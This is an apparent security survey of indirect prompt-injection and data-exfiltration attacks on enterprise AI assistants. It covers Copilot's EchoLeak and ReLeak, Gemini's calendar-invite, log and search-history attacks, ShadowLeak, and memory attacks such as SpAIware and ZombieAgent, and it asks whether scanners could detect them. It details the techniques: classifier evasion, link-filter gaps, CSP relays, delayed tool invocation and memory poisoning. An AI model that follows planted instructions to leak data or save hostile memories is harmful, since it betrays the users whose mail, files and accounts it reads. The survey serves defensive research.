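Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* summarises a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee runs an AI action that reads it. The instructions take effect with the employee's privileges, and the assistant can write internal data into the ticket, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive it. A tester needs the outsider's account both to submit the ticket and to confirm the leak by checking what the outsider can see in it.

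In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrated an attack through an uploaded file on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant. PromptArmor had only inferred that this route would work on Slack AI. A user uploads a document with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo appends tickets and Confluence pages to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. Switching off web search for the whole organisation didn't help, because the setting didn't disable the tool that opens web addresses. A user who returned to the chat saw only the suggested ticket changes.

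This test needed only one Atlassian account, because the attacker was an outsider with no login, represented by the file and the server log. A test can therefore involve two identities without two accounts, but a scanner with access only to the account and the chat would have seen an ordinary reply. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and found Rovo still vulnerable when it published on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes this flaw from RovoBlast, a link-based flaw that the security company Varonis reported and Atlassian fixed on 8 July.

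The 2024 attack required a click, but Slack's link previews can remove that step because Slack's servers may fetch a posted link to prepare the preview. Anthropic published an MCP server, since deprecated, that connected AI agents to Slack. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, untrusted text could manipulate an agent using that server into posting a link with private data in its address. Slack's preview software would then request the link, sending the data to the attacker. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the same risk for agents used through Telegram, and reports that the agent OpenClaw was exposed there by default.

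## Email attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker needed only the victim's email address to target Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot retrieves information from the mailbox, chats and files of the employee who asks the question, and anyone who knows the employee's address can send a message to that mailbox. By comparison, attacking Slack AI required an account in the victim's workspace.

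Aim Labs, then the research team of the security company Aim Security, exploited this in EchoLeak, an attack it published in June 2025. One email from outside a company could make Copilot leak private data without the victim clicking anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes each step of the attack and the ideas that didn't work. Outsiders cannot query Copilot, so an endpoint scan would need a licensed account in a tenant, a company's own separate part of Microsoft 365, just to start.

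### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker's log

Aim Labs wrote the email as a set of staff guides on topics such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and put the same instructions in every section. Anyone could send it, and the victim didn't have to open it. Aim Labs needed a mailbox that accepts outside mail, and a scan has no way to deliver such an email. Pasting the text into the chat instead would make it the user's own request.

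The repeated sections were meant to get the email retrieved. Search systems often turn each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A long email that the system splits into chunks has many embeddings, so it can match a wider range of questions than a short email with only one. Ravia calls the technique RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched documents.

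Aim Labs had also considered a subtler method, altering characters at random, such as writing 5 for s. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means identical. That is lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it searched by embedding, so the team settled for the headings. The headings worked for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

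A scan that sent Copilot a question about parental leave would have received a sensible answer or a message that Copilot had found nothing, because the test mailbox contained no hostile email. A tester can only see this step fail by planting the email and then asking the kind of question an employee would ask. Checking the sources under the answer wouldn't have helped much either, because the email included an instruction never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its references.

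Before retrieved text reaches the model, Microsoft checks it with classifiers for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its name for indirect prompt injection. Aim Labs got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. Reddy and Gujral note in *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study, that the classifier would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Many of the stock prompts in scanners, such as garak's Eiffel Tower probe, are just as overt. A scan would therefore probably have reported that the defence worked, if Microsoft applies the classifier to typed messages at all. Aim Labs could keep rewording its email but had little feedback, since the chat window probably looks the same whether the classifier blocks an email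 or the search misses it.

Once the model had the email, it followed an instruction to put the most sensitive item in its context into a web address. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, in which text from someone with no rights in the company makes the model use data that only insiders may see. The context holds the conversation so far, whatever Copilot fetched to answer the question, and some details that Microsoft loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could take anything in the context, but not everything the victim could open. A successful injection in a test account with no secrets would expose little.

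The attack still needed a way to send the data out. Aim Labs first considered a link to its own server with the secret in the address, as in the Slack AI attack, but Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. Its filter, however, recognised only one of the two ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation that chat programs use to format text. It missed links that put the address on a separate line, identified by a label, instead of directly beside the link text.

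A scan would have come closest to finding something here. Using any test account, a scanner could ask for a link in each form and read the replies to see which ones got past the filter. It might not have counted those links as failures, because the user in that conversation had asked for them. A probe like garak's test for covert requests to an outside server might have flagged them. Even then, the scan would have found only a gap in a filter, with nothing to connect it to an email.

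A link also needs a click, but an image doesn't, because the browser fetches it to display the answer. Markdown images have the same two forms as links, and the filter missed the same form in both. A scanner that only reads text would have received the line naming the image without fetching it. Aim Labs' attack needed a client that renders images, in this case a browser with the Copilot page open.

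The browser then blocked the image from Aim Labs' server because of Copilot's content security policy. A website sends this policy with a page to tell the browser which servers it may load content from, and it can list separate servers for images, scripts, fonts and other content. Browsers can fetch fonts as automatically as images, and a font's address can also carry data. The image list for Copilot's page had 29 different entries, mostly Microsoft addresses, including every site under Bing and SharePoint. A chat scan collects answers without loading the page, so it wouldn't have found the list. A web scanner such as ZAP can read the policy and warn about entries that are too broad, but that doesn't reveal what the servers behind those entries will do on request.

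Aim Labs searched the allowed servers for one that would fetch another address. SharePoint had a service for embedding outside content that did so, but the victim had to be connected to SharePoint and to have accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Teams had a similar service without those requirements. The browser requests the image from Teams, which the policy allows, and Teams fetches the attacker's address with the secret in it. This flaw is a server-side request forgery, a familiar type of web bug in which an attacker can make a server send requests on their behalf.

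The proof of the theft is a line in the attacker's server log. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image. A scan would not have had access to that log, and it would have had no reason to test a Teams address, which belongs to a different product. It could have triggered only the link filter part of the attack, and its detector might have missed the result. However, the attack required no source code or administrator rights, so any paying customer with a mailbox, a browser and a server could have built the same test.

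### Two severity scores and a claim to be first

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the public report followed on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. In the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the American agency CISA lists no exploitation but classes the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total.

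TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports Microsoft's severity score for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 7.5 (high). Both scores are for an attacker who needs no account and no help from the victim. They differ mainly because Microsoft counted the damage as spreading from the vulnerable component to another one, while the database did not. Microsoft also counted a limited ability to alter data.

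Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, which seems fair in a narrow sense. Earlier demonstrations that took private data generally required the user to point the assistant at a hostile page or document, or gave the attacker only certain data. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered prompt injection theoretical before EchoLeak, which is too strong. Rehberger had extracted email from ChatGPT through plugins two years earlier, and like EchoLeak, his attack was a researcher's demonstration, not a known theft. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. They share what he calls the lethal trifecta, meaning access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out.

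Aim Labs, which sells a guardrail against these design flaws, argued that other assistants that answer from retrieved documents have them too. In the eighteen months after EchoLeak, researchers kept finding attacks with the same three parts on Microsoft's own assistants.

### Attacks that arrive in a link

The security company Varonis published three of these attacks in 2026, each using a link that contained the attacker's text. Copilot accepts a prompt as part of its web address, so a link can open the assistant with a prompt already entered. If Copilot also runs that prompt, it follows the attacker's instructions in the victim's session. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection.

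The earliest attack, Reprompt, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to Varonis, whose account the Cloud Security Alliance republished, the victim clicked a link once, and Copilot then took further commands from the attacker's server. The attacker could use them to ask where the user lived or which files they had opened that day. Security tools couldn't determine from the link what data the attack would take, because the link didn't contain the questions. Reprompt needed no plugins or connectors. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

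Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) showed that the same opening worked against the search function of Copilot Enterprise, which covers a company's mail, calendar and files. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so anti-phishing tools had no basis for blocking it. Text in the link told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line, which could contain a login code, into the address of an image.

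Microsoft's software guarded against images like this by wrapping the finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would show it as plain text. But the answer appears on the screen while the model is still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the wrapping was applied. The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing's search-by-image function fetched the attacker's address. Bing had been on the list that Aim Labs published a year earlier.

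The attack used an ordinary prompt that a scanner could have sent to Copilot. If the scanner had read the finished answer, it would have found the image inside a code block and reasonably passed the answer. It could not have tested whether a stranger's link can enter the prompt, or what a browser does in the seconds before the answer is complete. Varonis needed a logged-in browser and a server log to find out. Microsoft identified the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and, according to Varonis, rated it critical.

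Varonis researchers found CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) by questioning Copilot in the chat. By then Copilot gave reasons why a prompt in a link could not run on its own. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes how the researchers asked Copilot to explain those reasons, the structure of its web addresses, links that lead deep into the application, and what happens when a page loads with text already in the input field. They phrased each question as a natural follow-up. Copilot gave a technical justification for every refusal, which narrowed the search for a way around it. Varonis calls this meta-hacking. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes the result as a chain that used malicious links and also planted instructions in Copilot's memory.

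Of the Copilot flaws, this is the one a prompt-based tool might have come closest to finding. Multi-turn attacks such as GOAT can hold this kind of conversation, and garak's agent_breaker probe already asks an agent to list its tools. But Copilot kept refusing and politely explained why, so a detector that looks for harmful replies would have passed the whole transcript. The answers were useful because they suggested what to try next. Turning them into an attack meant checking them, since a model can be wrong about the software around it, and opening altered links in a browser. A scanner would have needed a person, or a much more capable tool, to do that.

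Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patch on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University. In 2026, Rehberger described Copirate 365 (CVE-2026-24299), another attack on Microsoft's assistant with the same structure.

### ShadowLeak and requests from the vendor's servers

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser makes the first request, so someone watching its traffic would see it request an odd image from Teams or Bing. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware published in September 2025, left no such trace. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes reading sources and then writes a report.

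The victim had connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and asked it to go through recent messages, one of which contained hidden instructions. The agent collected personal details from another email and opened a web address that contained them. It used its own browsing tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers, so the data went from OpenAI to the attacker without passing through the victim's computer or company network. The attack didn't require a link or an image in the answer. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published.

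A traffic proxy on the victim's machine would have caught EchoLeak's request, even if nobody had read the attacker's log. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so only the attacker's server and OpenAI's own records show the theft. Filters on the answer and content security policies do not apply to ShadowLeak, since both act on what the browser displays. A scan that asked Deep Research for the same report would have received one with no sign of the theft.

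### ReLeak, a year and a half after EchoLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team returned to its old subject. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each begins as EchoLeak did, with an email that sits unread in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and the search brings the message up. The instructions looked like legitimate requests and so got past Microsoft's XPIA protections, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The attacks differ in how the data gets out:

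| CVE number | Way out | What contacts the attacker | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | Image in the answer | Bing, after the victim's browser loads the image | 15 November |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Link inside a file that Copilot creates | Microsoft's background processing of saved files | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-78501 | Program that Copilot runs | Copilot's code interpreter | 17 September |

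The image attack combines an email, as in EchoLeak, with a relay through Bing like SearchLeak's. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that SearchLeak still needed a click. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, weeks after Varonis announced that Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. The patch apparently closed one way of getting an image to Bing but left Bing available as a relay.

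In the file attack, Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address, and the document is saved to the company's OneDrive or SharePoint. The data can leak without anyone opening the document. In Cato's tests, Microsoft's servers sent it out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended. An endpoint scan grades each reply when it arrives and then moves on to the next prompt, but here the reply might say only that the requested document is ready. To notice the leak, a tester has to keep watching a server log after the chat ends.

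The code attack is the only one of the three for which a scan might have directly tested the route for sending data out. Copilot can write and run small Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. A scanner using a licensed test account could ask Copilot, without an email, to run a program that contacts an outside server. A plain request would probably have failed, since Cato had to get around the sandbox's restrictions first. If Copilot reported a successful connection, only the outside server's log could confirm it.

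Microsoft first scored the code interpreter flaw 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6. When Cato published, two of the three CVE numbers were still marked "reserved" (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*), so the public records for the image and file attacks did not yet contain details. Almost everything known about those two attacks so far comes from Cato. The code interpreter is also available to agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that those agents were vulnerable. Cato knew of no real attacks that used any of the three flaws.

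According to Faisal, Cato said that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the dates support it. Microsoft repaired each flaw after a report, and the next attack then used another feature that could reach an outside address. Copilot's new abilities made this easier, since an assistant that saves files and runs code has more ways to send data than one that only writes answers. A repair to how Copilot reads email would have blocked all three ReLeak attacks, regardless of how they sent the data out. Reddy and Gujral had recommended separating outside mail from a company's own documents in the model's input. They also mention that Microsoft's patches for EchoLeak reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external messages, though this leaves out mail that might be relevant.

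Cato found the ReLeak flaws partly by automated prompting. According to Antipov, the researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attack. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) also reports that Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks. A multi-turn scanner tests a chatbot in a similar way, so it is too broad to say that automated testing would have missed these flaws. But Cato's agents worked on attacks that began in a mailbox and ended at an outside server, and the researchers knew to look at both. A scanner pointed at Copilot's chat interface has access to neither the mailbox nor the server, however inventive its prompts.

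## Hidden instructions in calendar invites, logs and search history

An email is plainly a message from someone else. Assistants also read records that hardly look like messages, such as a meeting title, a line in a web service's log or an old search. If an outsider can write any part of such a record, that part can carry instructions, so a product's inputs extend well beyond its chat box. Between August 2025 and June 2026, researchers published attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through four kinds of record:

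| Record | Who can write in it | What makes Gemini read it | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in a person's Google Calendar | Anyone whose invitation the calendar accepts | A question about the schedule | A smart-home device, a phone app or a new calendar event |
| Entry in a company's Google Cloud logs | Anyone who can reach one of the company's public web services | A request to explain the log | A link in the summary |
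| Query in a person's search history | Any web page the person visits | A chat with the personalised version of Gemini | A link in the reply |
| Notification on an Android phone | Anyone who can message the phone | A request to read out new messages | Gemini's spoken answer, a smart-home device or a phone app |

### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assumed an attacker with a laptop, the victim's email address and no expertise in machine learning. The attacker invites the victim to a meeting and writes instructions for Gemini in the meeting's title. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once they respond. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, and point out that a spouse, boss or former friend may already count as a known sender. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined,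 but still on your calendar*, reports that email security companies have warned of a sharp rise in malicious invitations from ordinary criminals, which can stay on the calendar after a filter has quarantined the email.

The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini then fetches the events, and the planted title enters the model's input with them. The victim may never have seen that title. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, Calendar shows five events and hides a sixth behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini still reads it.

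Gemini combines a coordinating model with several agents, each of which has the tools for one service, such as Calendar or Google Home. Google allowed only the coordinator to start an agent, so the calendar agent could not use Google Home to open a window. But the coordinator reads the calendar agent's reports, including event titles. The planted titles contained instructions to wait for the user's next message, typically a "thanks", and then act. On the researchers' own accounts and devices, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. On Android phones it also joined a Zoom call and streamed video of the user, opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location, and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

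The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes and adapts its risk ratings from a car cybersecurity standard. Each scenario gets an impact score for the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Its likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment and expertise the attacker needs and how much the victim must do. Four scenarios are critical: video streaming, opening the windows, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads by email. Two are very high, four high, three medium and one low. So 10 of the 14 (71%) are high or above, although the abstract gives 73%. The abstract's figure would match 11 of 15 if it counted video streaming twice, since the researchers tested it through both an invitation and an email.

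"Likelihood" here means ease of attack. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini followed the planted instructions, and Nassi and colleagues give no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the calendar attack, notes that asking about the schedule does not guarantee that the planted text takes effect. There is less evidence for some of the 14 scenarios. The disinformation case comes from an earlier post by Rehberger, the phishing case extrapolates from a demonstration in which Gemini advertised a Kickstarter project, and Nassi and colleagues describe how the worm could spread but do not report running it.

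All of the invitation attacks are out of reach of an endpoint scan, which also has no way to see a window open.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google extended its confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, tightened its handling of web addresses and deployed a classifier to detect injected instructions. Google's statement in the paper calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a product in public use.

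The security company Miggo later found that instructions in a calendar event's description could make Gemini expose a user's meeting data, without a smart home or an outside server. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported the flaw on 19 January 2026, after Google had fixed it. When the user asked whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini read all the events, including the planted one. In the test Android Authority describes, it summarised the user's meetings for a specific day, pasted the summary into the description of a new event, and told the user the time was free.

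The attacker then read the new event. Çıtak (2026), in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites*, explains that many company calendar set-ups made it visible to them. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* now lists inviting people and changing an existing event's description as things Gemini cannot do. Neither limit would have stopped this attack, which created a new event and relied on the calendar's sharing settings.

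The data left through the calendar, so a tester watching a server log would have missed the leak. They would have had to check the calendar from the attacker's account. The wording was also hard to catch. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo described the text as something a user might plausibly write, and harmful only when Gemini acted on it with its permissions.

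### Server logs

An attacker can write to a company's logs without even having an email address. Web services often record each request along with its User-Agent, a line of text that is meant to identify the visitor's software but can contain anything. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes three flaws in Gemini products, all since fixed, one of which began with instructions in this field.

Tenable, a security company, set up a mock victim with a Cloud Function, a small program that Google Cloud runs when a web request arrives. It sent the function a request with planted text in a header, and Google Cloud stored the text in the victim's logs. Acting as the victim, Tenable then used Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run cloud systems, to explain the log entry. The planted text made the log record appear to end early, so the rest of the text looked like a separate instruction.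 Gemini included the attacker's message and a phishing link in its summary. Broader questions, such as which function had run most recently, could also bring the entry into the model's input.

The attacker needed no login, and Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that could take in such text. Tenable also outlined a worse attack, in which Gemini would list a company's public systems or faulty permissions and put the list into a link. It expected this to work because Cloud Assist can query that information, but did not report carrying it out. Google responded by no longer showing working links in log summaries. This keeps data from leaving through those links, but strangers can still write text in the User-Agent field.

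Tenable's list includes Vertex AI Endpoints, Google's service for hosting models, so a scan of a model hosted there could leave the scanner's own text in the logs. Any effect would appear in an administrator's session, long after the scanner had graded the model's replies.

A similar flaw emerged in 2026 in the open-source agent OpenClaw. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), versions before 2026.2.13 copied headers from some incoming connections into their logs without cleaning them or limiting their length. Eye Security, which described the risk, points out that OpenClaw reads its own logs when a user asks it for help debugging. Eye Security also reported that OpenClaw noticed the planted text in a sandbox test and raised an alert, so the test showed that a stranger's text could reach the model but not that the model would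 obey it.

### Search history

Tenable found that any web page could add searches a visitor had never made to their search history, which Gemini's search personalisation used to tailor answers. A script on the page sent the visitor's browser to Google with a search of the attacker's choosing, then cancelled the navigation after Google had logged the query, so the visitor stayed on the page.

Google seemed to log only searches made in the main browser window, so a hidden frame inside the page would not work. Gemini also did not process long queries or certain characters. Tenable split its instructions across several searches and repeated them in bulk, which made the attack much more reliable against someone with a long search history. When the victim next talked to the personalised Gemini, Gemini put their saved information and location into a link in its reply. Clicking the link sent the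 data to the attacker. Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

To find this flaw, a tester needs a hostile web page, a browser that visits it and an account with personalisation switched on. A scanner's test account may have no search history unless its owner has added some.

The remaining flaw Tenable found, in Gemini's browsing tool, could leak data without the user clicking anything. Tenable made the tool fetch a web address that contained the user's saved information. Tenable typed the prompt directly into the chat, so a scanner could have sent it too. But an earlier attempt had failed because Gemini flagged the request as suspicious. The version that worked imitated Gemini's internal browsing command, which Tenable had seen in the "Show thinking" display. A scanner with stock prompts would probably have recorded the earlier refusal as a pass.

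### How the finders learned what Gemini read

The documentation for a chat interface does not usually list everything that the product adds to the model's input besides the user's message, so the people who found these vulnerabilities had to work that out.

The calendar was the easiest case because Google tells users that Gemini can show and create events. According to Tenable's *Why Google's Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*, Google has also warned Gmail users about indirect attacks through emails, calendar invites and files. These examples do not include logs or search history.

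While evaluating Cloud Assist, Tenable noticed that its summaries drew on raw log text as well as metadata. The interface shortened the prompt by default, but the researchers could expand "Additional prompt details" to see the text sent to the model, including the planted instructions. Outside testers rarely get to see a model's actual input. The search history feature's stated purpose made it clear that Gemini read the user's search history, and Tenable discovered that someone other than the user could write to it.

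After Google had dealt with the calendar attacks, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, looked for another input and found Android notifications. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) explains that Gemini's tool for reading notifications passes on text from incoming messages, so an SMS, WhatsApp or Slack message can carry instructions. In one test, the instructions made Gemini announce a fake message as if it came from a real contact. The attacker did not need to know the contact's name, because the instructions told Gemini to use the first genuine one in the notification list.

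### Whether a scanner could plant the records

As with email, a tester could extend a scanner to plant invitations or web requests. The scanner would need a second account or a public service to write through, and a way to ask the product a question that makes it retrieve the planted record. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) applies this kind of test to agents that read cloud logs and fix faults. It places 42 records in real Amazon cloud storage and logs, 32 with planted commands and 10 harmless. It then has a test agent read them and intercepts every command the agent tries to run.

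Shah tested eight models in April 2026, with five trials per record. When the agent's instructions allowed it to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command exactly as written in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Llama also tried to run a dangerous command in 22 of 50 control trials with harmless records, so without those controls a tester could have wrongly attributed such commands to the attack.

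*LogJack* also shows why pasting the same text into a chat is a poor substitute for putting it in a log. When the 32 planted commands were inside log entries, Azure's filter caught one and Google's caught none, yet both detected the same text on its own. A scanner that sent only the bare text would have reported that the filters worked. The task and wording also matter. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 200 security logs per condition and found that blunt commands to override its instructions had no effect. Summarising the logs was much riskier than classifying them, so a scan that tested only classification would have understated the risk.

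Shah did not test a commercial product, and knew from the start that the agent would read the logs. Google likewise knew that Gemini read calendar entries, so it could test them. It reran the researchers' prompts with many variations and declared its defences robust in the statement it gave them on 26 June 2025. SafeBreach reported the notification attacks on 17 August. Google's work partly protected Gemini against these attacks. Gemini refused every time a message told it to open a window after the user's next reply, and SafeBreach had to find a way around that check. But changing Gemini's spoken replies took only minor changes to the calendar wording. A scanner with thorough calendar tests could have passed Gemini that summer while the notification attacks still worked.

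Some of the search for inputs could also be automated. A tester could put a different harmless word in every field an outsider can write, ask ordinary questions and look for those words in the replies. This would work only for fields the tester had thought of, and only if the model repeated the word. The tool list that garak's agent_breaker probe requests might have revealed the notification reader, but not who writes the text that the tool returns. The vendor is in a much better position because its engineers can list what they put into the model's input and give that list to whoever runs the scan.

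Attackers could probably hide instructions in other inputs too. Tenable named cloud resource metadata as one possibility. Nassi and colleagues expected attackers to try Google Maps and YouTube. For instance, an attacker could list a fake restaurant whose name contains instructions, which Gemini would read when someone nearby asked where to eat. Neither group reported testing these inputs.

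## Attacks that persist or wait for a later request

The calendar attacks on Gemini took effect only after the user sent one more message. Other attacks take effect only in a new conversation, which may start days later. Both kinds depend on what an assistant carries over between requests.

Conversation state is everything in the current chat, including any text the assistant has fetched, and it ends with the chat, while memory belongs to the account and carries over to later chats. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, the model in ChatGPT has a tool for saving notes about the user, on request or when something seems important, and ChatGPT adds these notes to the operator's instructions in every conversation. The feature is on by default. Agents such as OpenClaw often keep their memory in text files, which they load at the start of a session and can edit.

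A scan usually starts a fresh conversation for each test so that one prompt cannot influence the answer to the next. This also hides delayed effects. If a request makes the assistant save a harmful instruction and then answer normally, the detector passes the answer, the scanner resets, and the instruction takes effect in a conversation that the scanner never opens. If the scanner instead reuses one account without a reset, a later prompt may fail because of a note that an earlier prompt planted.

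In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compare injection that acts within a single task and injection that persists to two forms of cross-site scripting, an attack that puts hostile code into a web page. In the reflected form, the site returns the code only in response to a particular request, while in the stored form it saves the code and serves it again later. Gadgil and colleagues note that AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agent security, tests injection only within a single task.

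### SpAIware in the ChatGPT Mac app

In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June Rehberger sent a demonstration that used the same weakness to steal data. Rehberger later described the attack on the blog Embrace The Red in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

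The user asks ChatGPT to look at a hostile page or document, and text in it makes ChatGPT save an instruction to memory. The instruction is to include an image, which can be invisible, in its replies and to put the conversation in the image's address. From then on, even in new chats, the attacker's server receives what the user types and what ChatGPT answers.

Rehberger had reported the image trick in April 2023. OpenAI responded that December with a check on whether an address was safe to display, but each client had to apply the check, and at first only the web version did. The Mac and Android apps released in 2024 lacked it, so testing SpAIware on the ChatGPT website would not have shown whether it worked in the Mac app.

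OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247. The fix blocked the image route, but web pages could still write to ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger gives no success rate. The planted text had stopped working in July and Rehberger had to find a new version, so a scanner replaying the old text then would have reported the problem as solved.

### Gemini and the user's next reply

Google's defence against this kind of memory attack was that Gemini generally avoided sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around it with delayed tool invocation, in which the injected text asks Gemini to act only after the user's next reply. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes the test.

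Rehberger uploaded a document about Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary by stating that it should save certain facts if the user gave one of a few common replies, and then offering to say more. When Rehberger accepted the offer, Gemini treated the reply as a user request and saved the false facts, including that Rehberger was 102 years old. Rehberger then asked about their age, and Gemini answered from the saved memory. The harm is misinformation that can affect later conversations.

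A scan that could upload the document might have caught the attack, because the condition was visible in the summary. A detector that checked only for the harmful act would have passed the summary, since Gemini had saved nothing yet. The tester had to answer "yes" and then look at the saved facts to see the act.

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after first reporting the technique it used, delayed tool invocation. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low and had not fixed it at publication. Techzine reported that Google had restricted links in Gemini's answers after earlier attacks, but had not addressed delayed tool invocation because there was no longer a known way to send data out. By the time SafeBreach tested Gemini later in 2025, it refused a simple version of the technique.

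### Two later attacks on ChatGPT's memory

According to Tenable, ChatGPT opens web pages through a second model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories or conversation, so instructions on a hostile page can't make it reveal them. But SearchGPT's answer goes into the conversation, where ChatGPT reads it. Instructions that Tenable put in a blog comment made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them when the user sent another message. A display bug could hide the added instructions from the user.

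The same route could make ChatGPT save an instruction to leak data in every response of any conversation. To get the data past OpenAI's address check, Tenable used Bing's redirect links, which the check always allowed. It had Bing index one page for each letter, then made ChatGPT display the links in an order that spelled out the secret. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws. Several still worked in ChatGPT 5 when Tenable published, although Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on the older GPT-4o. Tenable reports no success rates.

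Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around two other restrictions. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used connectors, the links to services such as Gmail. It also refused to open an attacker's web address that came from memory. The attack got around both by reversing the order, since ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards.

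The victim shares a file that makes ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. The first is to read an email with a certain subject whenever the user sends a message, and to follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user shares. The web addresses are in the email, since ChatGPT would refuse to open any stored in its memory. From then on, each message triggers the theft, even in a new chat. As in ShadowLeak, the requests come from OpenAI's servers. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

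A tester who tried the connector first and the memory second would have concluded that OpenAI's separation of the two worked. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025 and sent an improved version of the attack three days later. It reported a 100% success rate for this version but did not give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* that OpenAI restricted the opening of links found in emails, which again blocks a route for data to leave.

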